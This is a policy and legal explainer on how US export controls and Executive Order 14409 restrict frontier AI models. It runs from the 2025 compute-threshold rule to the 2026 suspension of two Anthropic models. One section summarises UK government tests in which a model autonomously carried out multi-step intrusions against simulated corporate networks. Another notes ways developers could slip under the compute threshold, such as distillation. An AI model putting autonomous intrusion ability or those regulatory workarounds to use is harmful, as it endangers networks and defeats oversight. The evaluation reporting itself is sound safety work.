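# How governments decide which AI models to restrict through export controls, and how those decisions shape later releases

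## What export controls are and how they can reach an AI model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it took both models offline worldwide. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

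The letter was an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign people or places. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on civilian technology with military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out what companies must do.

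### When a transaction needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims very wide jurisdiction but requires licences in only a small part of it. Under *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), nearly every item inside the United States, and nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world, is "subject to the EAR". *Part 736* opens with the rule that a company may proceed without a licence unless a provision requires one. Whether one is required depends on five things: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it, what they will use it for, and conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project.

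An exporter ordinarily starts by looking for its item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code number and one or more reasons for control. It then checks those reasons against the destination on a chart of countries. If the chart shows a licence requirement, the exporter needs a licence or must qualify for a standing exception. Items with no entry get the label EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

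BIS can also require a licence for certain users and uses, whatever the item is, so an ordinary office laptop can need one if the buyer is a foreign military intelligence unit.

These rules cover other transactions besides sending something abroad. The examples below involve a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, in a hypothetical case where BIS controls both the weights and the training code.

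| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export | Shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States | A developer in California copies the weights to a customer's server in Germany |
| Reexport | Shipping or transmitting the item from one foreign country to another | The German customer sends the copy on to Singapore |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use inside one foreign country | The German customer gives the copy to another German firm |
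| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An Indian engineer in the California office reads the training code |

The deemed export is the least intuitive of these because nothing leaves the building. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the Indian engineer's reading counts as an export to India. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as typical ways a release can happen without a file transfer.

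Under Part 734, sending unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts it end to end, meets the specified cryptographic standards, gives no third party the means of decryption, and does not deliberately store the data in any of a listed group of countries. Under that wording, a developer could keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without a licence. If the developer gives someone the key knowing that this will release controlled technology, it needs the same permission as for the technology itself.

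### A published rule or a letter to one company

BIS can impose a new control by publishing a rule that adds an entry to the control list. The entry describes the item by its technical features, so every company can check its own products against it. BIS did this for model weights in January 2025 with entry 4E091. It also has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control while it works out a permanent classification. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq in 2026, suggested that BIS could use this category for AI models once it had identified the technical parameters that concerned it.

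BIS can instead send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular items, transactions or activities. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Commerce Department Warns of Export Diversion Risks* (2024), the letter also explains how to apply and how BIS will review applications. A recipient that goes ahead without a licence violates the EAR and risks administrative or criminal penalties. This distinguishes the letter from milder BIS notices, such as "red flag" letters, which ask a company to look harder at a customer or voluntarily stop dealing with it.

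The letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) act quickly. One is-informed clause in the 2022 edition of the regulations even allows oral notice, followed by written confirmation within two working days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The letter is also discreet. BIS usually controls users through public lists such as the Entity List, but its July 2024 guidance presented letters as a way to warn companies about other parties that might divert goods to restricted users. Diversion means passing a controlled item to a user or use that the control is meant to prevent.

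BIS had already used the instrument on a whole product line before it turned to AI models. On 9 April 2025 it required a licence for exports to China of the H20, an AI chip made by Nvidia. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the requirement came in a private letter, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. When the government reversed its position in July 2025, it issued no public document.

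The choice of instrument therefore affects what other developers can learn. A published entry gives them a test to apply to their own products, even if they think it's a bad one. A letter binds only its recipient, so a rival with an equally capable product has no new duty and no text to help it judge whether it will be restricted next.

### Published technology and open weights

Unclassified technology or software falls outside BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, according to *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR text of August 2026). This includes making it available in libraries, at open conferences or on a website that anyone can visit.

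This matters for AI because some developers publish their models' weights and others keep them private. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights and a permissive licence, according to the National Law Review, while the leading American models run only on computers that their developers control or rent. Once weights are public under section 734.7, an entry on the control list no longer covers them. A letter under the military-intelligence rule, described below, cannot cover them either, since that rule applies only to items subject to the EAR. A control aimed at a dangerous capability can therefore restrict a closed model but not an open one with the same capability.

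The exclusion applies only if recipients are free to pass the material on. The word "open" is used loosely in AI, so a model described that way may not qualify. A developer that gives its weights only to approved applicants and forbids them to share the files would have a weak claim to have published them.

BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion for published material before. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a firearm stay controlled after publication, and so does encryption software unless it meets special conditions. The firearm files are dangerous because they are ready to use, and one could say the same of model weights. Section 734.7 makes no specific exception for weights, but BIS wrote the rule and could amend it.

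One kind of control, on the activities of US persons, still applies after a model is published. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in a January 2021 rule that ECRA directs the President to control what US persons do in connection with weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence services, as well as the movement of goods. Part 736 forbids a US person, without a licence, to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows will support a military intelligence service in one of the listed countries. Under this text, an American consultant would need a licence to help Russian military intelligence set up a freely downloadable model, even though the model itself would not need one.

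### Weights, know-how and hosted access

"Controlling an AI model" can mean at least three different things, and they fit the definitions above unequally well.

Model weights fit export controls best because they are a file, and sending that file abroad is plainly a transmission out of the United States. Whoever receives it can run the model on their own machines, train it further and try to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the file, so a control on weights has to work before the first copy leaves the country.

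How export controls apply to model weights inside the United States is less obvious. The definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read. Weights are about as hard to read as object code, but BIS put them in an entry whose letter E marks technology (D marks software). Under that classification, showing the weights to a foreign employee in the United States would be a deemed export.

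A second target is the know-how to build a model, including training methods, source code and developers' unwritten experience. The EAR calls most of this "technology", which the Mayer Brown lawyers paraphrase as information required to develop, produce or use an item. The deemed-export rule matters most here because people of many nationalities work in the offices where this know-how is held, so a licence requirement can determine who may attend a meeting.

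With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export at all. In practice, it is the easiest of the three to cut off because the provider can refuse further requests, so a control imposed after release can still have an effect.

Access to a model is hard to cut off selectively because many requests come from software rather than a logged-in person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note for the law firm's clients, describes internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a model automatically. A foreign employee may be using a restricted model through a sales platform without knowing it, and the provider may see only the American company that holds the account.

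### The emerging-technology provision and the military-intelligence rule

According to the Mayer Brown lawyers, the June 2026 letter invoked section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, which is part of ECRA, and section 744.22 of the EAR.

Congress wrote section 4817 for technologies too new to have a place on the control list. In the copy kept by FindLaw, current to January 2024, it works in two stages. The President first sets up a regular process, involving the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State among others, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover. The agencies must take three things into account:

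- the development of such technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that controls may have on their development in the United States;
- how effective controls would be at limiting their spread to foreign countries.

The process must also include a period for public notice and comment.

For AI models, the first consideration includes foreign availability, meaning whether a comparable model can be obtained from a source the control doesn't cover. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to the National Law Review. An official could read that gap as a lead worth protecting or as a reason to expect little from a control. The second consideration covers domestic harm, such as lost foreign customers or foreign researchers shut out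 of their own projects. The third overlaps with the first but also covers theft and evasion. Congress set no thresholds for any of them and did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

In the second stage, the Secretary of Commerce establishes "appropriate controls" on the identified technology, either by regulation or through interim controls. The section gives the example of an interim control that informs a particular person that an export now needs a licence, which provides the statutory basis for imposing a control by letter. When setting the level of control, the Secretary must consider which countries already face restrictions and the technology's potential users and uses. At a minimum, subject to some exceptions, the Secretary must require a licence for exports to embargoed countries. The Secretary does not have to require one for a finished item that a US company generally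 sells to its customers, though the provision does not forbid it.

Interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The most natural reading is that identification, including its comment period, comes first, although having to wait for public comment would make an interim control much less useful in an emergency. Four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department about this order on 18 June 2026, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They cited subsection (b)(2)(B), which concerns how strict a control should be, as the source of the interagency and notice requirements, but those are in (a)(2).

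The general rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, last updated in February 2025, forbids anyone to send any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without a licence if they know it is meant for a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries. It applies whether or not the item involves new technology. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and those in the EAR's terrorism and embargo groups. The section also names specific military-intelligence units, including some in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

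Both terms have narrow definitions. A military-intelligence user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian spy agencies do not qualify, and BIS covers other government intelligence bodies in a different section. A military-intelligence use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items that support one of these organisations, or building something into such items. A GRU unit that used an AI model to find flaws in foreign software would fall more easily under the definition of a user than under the definition of a use.

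Paragraph (b), the is-informed clause, allows BIS to require a licence for specific transactions because of "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" such a use or user. BIS may notify a company individually or publish the notice in the Federal Register. The requirement does not depend on what the exporter knows, and the item need not be on the control list. The risk must still concern the listed countries or their military-intelligence services, wherever those services operate. A company that receives such a notice is unlikely to get a licence, since BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

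## 2023 to 2025: restricting models by the computing power used to train them

The US government first singled out powerful AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies with models above these thresholds had to describe their safety tests and how they protected the models' weights, but they could still release the models or send them abroad.

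The order also called for advice on models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in response. The report recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but watch for risks and prepare to act on them.

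The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew on both documents for the first export control on AI models, which was part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It kept the 10^26 threshold but attached a licence requirement to it, and it cited the 2024 report when it exempted models with open weights. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, but the rule remained because its legal basis was ECRA.

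Most of the rule concerned chips. BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted most sales to close allies. For most other countries, it capped the computing power they could import between 2025 and 2027, with higher caps for data centre operators that passed a security review. The caps for operators approved in a single country were about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind what BIS thought a frontier developer would need. The chip limits supported the rule's controls on model weights, because a country that could not import the best weights might otherwise buy enough chips to train its own.

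According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, BIS believed that no existing model met the criteria for restricting model weights, but it expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

### What entry 4E091 covered

BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters here means weights, the values a model learns in training. The developer must count the operations used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and in all later training, such as fine-tuning. Operations used to collect and select the data do not count.

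The Bureau of Industry and Security included a sample calculation. In a simple network with N parameters, passing one piece of data forward takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the network to correct the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes this many operations in total:

C = 6ND

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) that it processes in training. A model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20% over the threshold of 10^26, so without an exemption its developer would need a licence to send the weights abroad.

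The formula is approximate. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should be the number of parameters used per token, because the entry counts training operations. A developer would also have to add the operations used in any fine-tuning.

Developers could get around the threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. BIS tried to prevent this with a rule on generated data. When more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single model, the developer must also count the operations spent on generating that data. If the generating model's weights are unpublished, the developer must count the operations spent on training it too. Suppose a company uses the model above to write a fifth of the training data for a smaller model, and publishes neither the data nor the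 larger model's weights. The smaller model has 7 × 10^10 parameters and trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which takes only 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Generating the data adds about 6 × 10^24 operations, and including the larger model's training brings the total to about 1.3 × 10^26, so the smaller model needs a licence as well.

### Published models and the moving threshold

BIS exempted every model whose weights are published, as defined in section 734.7, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. At the time, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now, citing safety research by small groups and translation software built by small firms as examples of those benefits.

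Note 2 to the entry also exempted some closed models. BIS saw little point in controlling closed models weaker than the best published model, because a hostile government has no reason to steal a model when it can download a stronger one. A closed model was exempt if its developer trained it with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The comparison assumes the most efficient published training methods, so the threshold can be lower than the compute actually used to train the published model.

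Suppose someone publishes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no published method could match it with less compute. The closed model from the example used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is below that figure, so its developer no longer needs a licence under the entry. If published methods would let a developer match the open model with only 10^26 operations, the closed model would stay under control because it exceeds this lower figure, even though it used less compute than the open model.

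BIS added that the figure should not fall as algorithms improve, "to provide certainty". *The Parting Blow*, a note on the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the threshold could only "float upwards". A developer whose model had become exempt could therefore expect it to stay exempt. The exemption does not depend on where the published model comes from, so a Chinese company could have raised the American threshold by publishing a strong enough model.

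The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that the exempt models were less powerful than the best open model, but the wording of the entry compares training compute, not capability. BIS had observed that closed developers have private techniques for getting more capability from the same compute. A model built with those techniques could outperform every open model and still qualify for the exemption.

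Companies could ask BIS to classify their models or do it themselves, using any available BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body. Lawyers at ArentFox Schiff thought self-classification might give exporters "a headache (or nightmares)".

Many companies train open models further on their own data, and BIS did not want each of them to need a licence. Such a model remained exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the Note 2 figure, whichever was higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once the Note 2 figure passes 10^26, so with a figure of 2 × 10^26, a company could add up to 5 × 10^25 operations. BIS's explanation gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, which looks like a mistake, because the entry, which is the operative text, has 2.5 × 10^25.

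### Who could receive the weights

The licence requirement applied to every foreign destination, including allies. BIS then created a licence exception for companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list omitted many friendly countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal.

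For a model that no exemption covered, the restrictions depended on where the ultimate parent company was based as well as where the weights would be located.

| Recipient | Treatment under the rule |
| --- | --- |
| A German company storing the weights securely in Germany | Licence exception, so no application |
| The same company storing them securely in Brazil | Licence exception, so no application |
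| The same company in Germany, without the required security | Licence needed, with a presumption of approval |
| The Paris subsidiary of an Indian company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

BIS gave inconsistent accounts of its policy, announcing in one passage a presumption of denial for every application involving these weights, on the grounds that a single diversion could be disastrous, and in another a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself applies the presumption of denial only to companies based outside those destinations.

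BIS also exempted from the licence requirement deemed exports to foreign staff who were permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the other listed places. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a California developer, for example, could have kept working with the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also claimed authority over weights trained abroad. It argued that training at this scale requires advanced chips, and that many foreign developers use chips made with American technology. It treated the data centre as a plant, the chips as a major component of the plant and the weights as the plant's product. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on the control list, so were the weights. A French developer that trained a covered model in Paris on such chips would have needed an American licence to send it to a Brazilian company, and the bureau would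 have refused the licence by default. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other hardware would not have changed this.

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the regulation's text, includes a warning to cloud companies in the United States. If a cloud company helped to train a covered model for a customer with a parent company outside the listed places, there was a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country. The cloud company should ask whether the customer intended to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. Otherwise it might share the blame for a violation.

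The rule did not restrict hosted access. BIS wrote that it imposed "no new restrictions" on the applications and programming interfaces through which most people use models. BIS considered this an advantage, because foreign users could benefit from an advanced model while its weights stayed in a secure location. If the rule had been in force in June 2026, officials could not have used it to cut off foreign customers who used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the internet.

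### The case for counting compute

BIS's reason for controlling weights was that a mistake would be hard to undo. Its example was a terrorist group that, with a single copy, could gain permanent access to everything a model can do.

BIS based the 10^26 threshold on the foreign-availability argument from section 4817. The weights of models below the threshold were already stored around the world, and foreign developers had comparable models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, those above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

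Using compute as the measure has practical advantages that BIS only partly explained. Developers set a compute budget before training, so a company can know months ahead that it will need a licence. Capability tests have to wait until a model exists, and their results depend on how skilfully testers draw out its abilities. A count of operations is harder to dispute, though it relies on the developer's own records, which outsiders can't easily check.

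BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, but it cited a narrower consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers often change their architectures and training methods. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

### The case against it

Evidence against a fixed threshold appeared almost immediately. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published DeepSeek-V3, which it said uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A week after BIS issued its rule, DeepSeek published R1, built on V3, and reported that it performed about as well as o1, a leading OpenAI model, on mathematics and programming. These were DeepSeek's own figures, and similar scores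 on some benchmarks do not show that two models are equally capable overall. Still, they suggest that a company could come close to the frontier in important respects without approaching 10^26 operations.

R1 also exposed a weakness in BIS's rule on generated data. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller open models on them, which made those models much better at reasoning. The examples were a tiny share of the models' total training, far below the 10% at which the rule begins to apply. A developer could therefore have given a smaller model much of a large closed model's skill without counting any of the large model's compute. A company that collected its examples from a rival's closed model over the internet might not know how much compute had gone into that model.

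Models such as o1 and R1 work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can use more computation on a question. Entry 4E091 is based on the number of operations used in training, so it excludes this later computation. BIS's chip controls, the other half of the rule, partly addressed this gap, because anyone who obtained the weights would still need chips to run them for long periods.

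Probably the most important objection is that a count of operations has no connection to any particular danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. Such a specialised model can be small, which is why the 2023 executive order had the lower threshold for biological data, but BIS put no such threshold in the entry. Conversely, a developer whose very large model posed none of the dangers that worried BIS would still have needed a licence.

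A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models and thought controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If that gap is typical, foreign models will offer the capabilities that a threshold set at the frontier was meant to protect in less than a year. The exemption tied to published models would correct for this only when a developer released the weights of a strong enough model.

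These problems are a stronger argument against using compute as the sole test for a licence than against using it as a first filter. A government could use compute to choose which models to examine before release, then decide whether to require a licence based on the results. BIS instead based the licence requirement directly on compute and used its benchmark comparison only to exempt models.

### The objections and the decision not to enforce

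Industry representatives criticized the rule on the day it came out, mostly over chips and procedure. Jason Oxman, head of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, said that BIS had rushed a complex rule without properly consulting those affected. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, he warned that the rule could break up global supply chains and discourage the use of American technology, and asked the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. Ned Finkle of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the rule would do nothing for security and would restrict technology already common in gaming computers.

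Finkle's complaint about gaming computers has little bearing on 4E091, because the models it covered did not yet exist. Oxman's point about consultation applies to both halves of the rule. BIS had published the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately and invited comments afterwards, as ECRA allows. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in a statement to FedScoop and other outlets that her department had considered the technology's development, adversaries' capabilities and allies' wish to share in the benefits.

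The Bureau of Industry and Security had given companies 120 days to prepare, until 15 May 2025, and a year to meet the security conditions on stored weights. It received 67 public comments in that time, according to the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

No company had to comply with the rule, because in May 2025 BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, including the licence requirements due to start on 15 May. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement later. The government's 2025 regulatory agenda listed the item under a new title, "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". By June 2026 officials were judging models by how well they could hack instead of by the number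 of operations used to train them.

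## April to June 2026: from computing power to hacking ability

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, gave US officials a specific danger to measure. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's reason, which was that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

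Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix their own software before other developers had equally capable models. The scheme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

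Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking skill to its general skill with code. A government that restricts such a model because of its hacking skill therefore also restricts all its other uses.

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials "have figured everything out". This was a sharp change of tone from February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*).

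### What the British test measured

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published some of the most detailed independent evidence on Mythos Preview. It first tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at that level. Each exercise tests only a few skills, whereas a real attack requires many steps in sequence.

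The institute therefore also used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

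In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as wide as 3 successes against 6 would still appear by chance 37% of the time with only ten attempts each (by Fisher's exact test). The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

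The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access to them. A real attacker would first have to obtain that access. The simulated networks in the tests also had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore do not show whether it could break into a well-defended bank. In one respect they probably understate its ability, because the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens and performance was still rising at that limit.

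Weakly defended networks are still a concern. Executive Order 14409, discussed below, lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need help with cyber defence. Their networks presumably resemble the simulation more than a large bank's network does.

### Restriction by objection

The White House tried to limit access to Mythos Preview before it had a formal policy for doing so. In late April it told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of roughly 120 (Bloomberg, cited in The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Officials cited security and a possible shortage of computing capacity for government users. Anthropic told Axios that capacity was "not a constraint" and that talks about adding partners were continuing (*Washington has a new Anthropic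 problem*, 2026).

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, a larger expansion than the one officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the US government. The announcement does not explain how the two sides settled the earlier objection, so other developers could learn little from it about what officials would accept.

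Meanwhile, officials were working on a more regular process for reviewing models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan by the Office of the National Cyber Director to have the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. One source said this work had begun before Mythos, so the model may have sped up a policy change already under way. Economic officials worried about delays to new products, while security officials worried about a major cyberattack. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models.

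### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the government's own defences, including a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a test and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department through its standards institute.

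Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and for a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department is not on this shorter list. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

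Read literally, the clause has the NSA director set the threshold but does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray interpret it to mean that the NSA does both, which seems the natural reading because the agency administers the test.

**Section 3(b)** describes what a developer may do under the framework:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
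- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. A developer that followed every step would give the model to the government first, then to chosen partners, then to everyone else. The order sets no length for the partner stage. It also has no procedure for when officials find something alarming during their 30 days, and section 3 gives them no power to extend the period or stop the release.

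The joint choice of trusted partners worried people who otherwise disagreed about the order. A trusted partner can repair its systems before its competitors know what the model can do. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, law professors who supported the framework, warned that officials could use this power to pick winners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, feared that an administration could use the power against companies it was in conflict with. This might apply to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models.

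**Section 3(c)** says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. A source told Axios that presidential adviser David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had pushed for language prohibiting mandatory licensing (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The clause is weaker than a prohibition because it only stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licence requirement, and the agency can still rely on another law. Section 5 adds that the order does not impair any authority a department already has by law.

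The order therefore left the Commerce Department's licensing power under ECRA unchanged. Ten days later the department used that power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The agencies still had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed that draft in full. The draft gave the government up to 90 days of access, compared with 30 in the signed order. The lobbying firm BGR Group found only one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted on the framework. The draft was already voluntary, and its section 3(c) had the same wording as the signed order's. If Sacks won those concessions, as Axios reported, he probably won them before 21 May.

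Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken with Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta between the previous evening and that morning. One source attributed the decision to a general dislike of regulation. Gizmodo also cites a Politico report that too few chief executives could attend the ceremony, but that would not explain why the number of days then changed.

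The length of the review was a substantial objection. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accepted that developers who took part would release their models later than those who did not. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who had counted six model releases in a recent three-month period. At that rate, a 90-day review could leave officials examining half a dozen models at once, and they were unsure that CAISI had enough staff to do so. Another concern was whether developers could still give a model to allied governments to test themselves during those 90 days. If they could not, this would have affected the British institute whose results had helped to show why testing mattered.

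WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the order's revival to White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, working with Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, but Trump approved the text once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30.

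Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. That would be true for a developer whose own final checks take a month anyway and can run alongside the government's. It is less obviously true for one that had planned to release directly to the public, since the framework also has a partner stage.

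### Hacking ability as a criterion

The new criterion corrects the main fault of the compute threshold, which was not tied to any particular danger. It would cover a small, efficiently trained model that could take over a company's network, but not a huge model that was poor at hacking. Developers would also have less to gain from distillation, since the test measures what the finished model can do.

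But section 3 covers only models that are good at hacking. It would not cover a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon, a risk that BIS had cited in 2025. The order contains no equivalent test for biology or chemistry.

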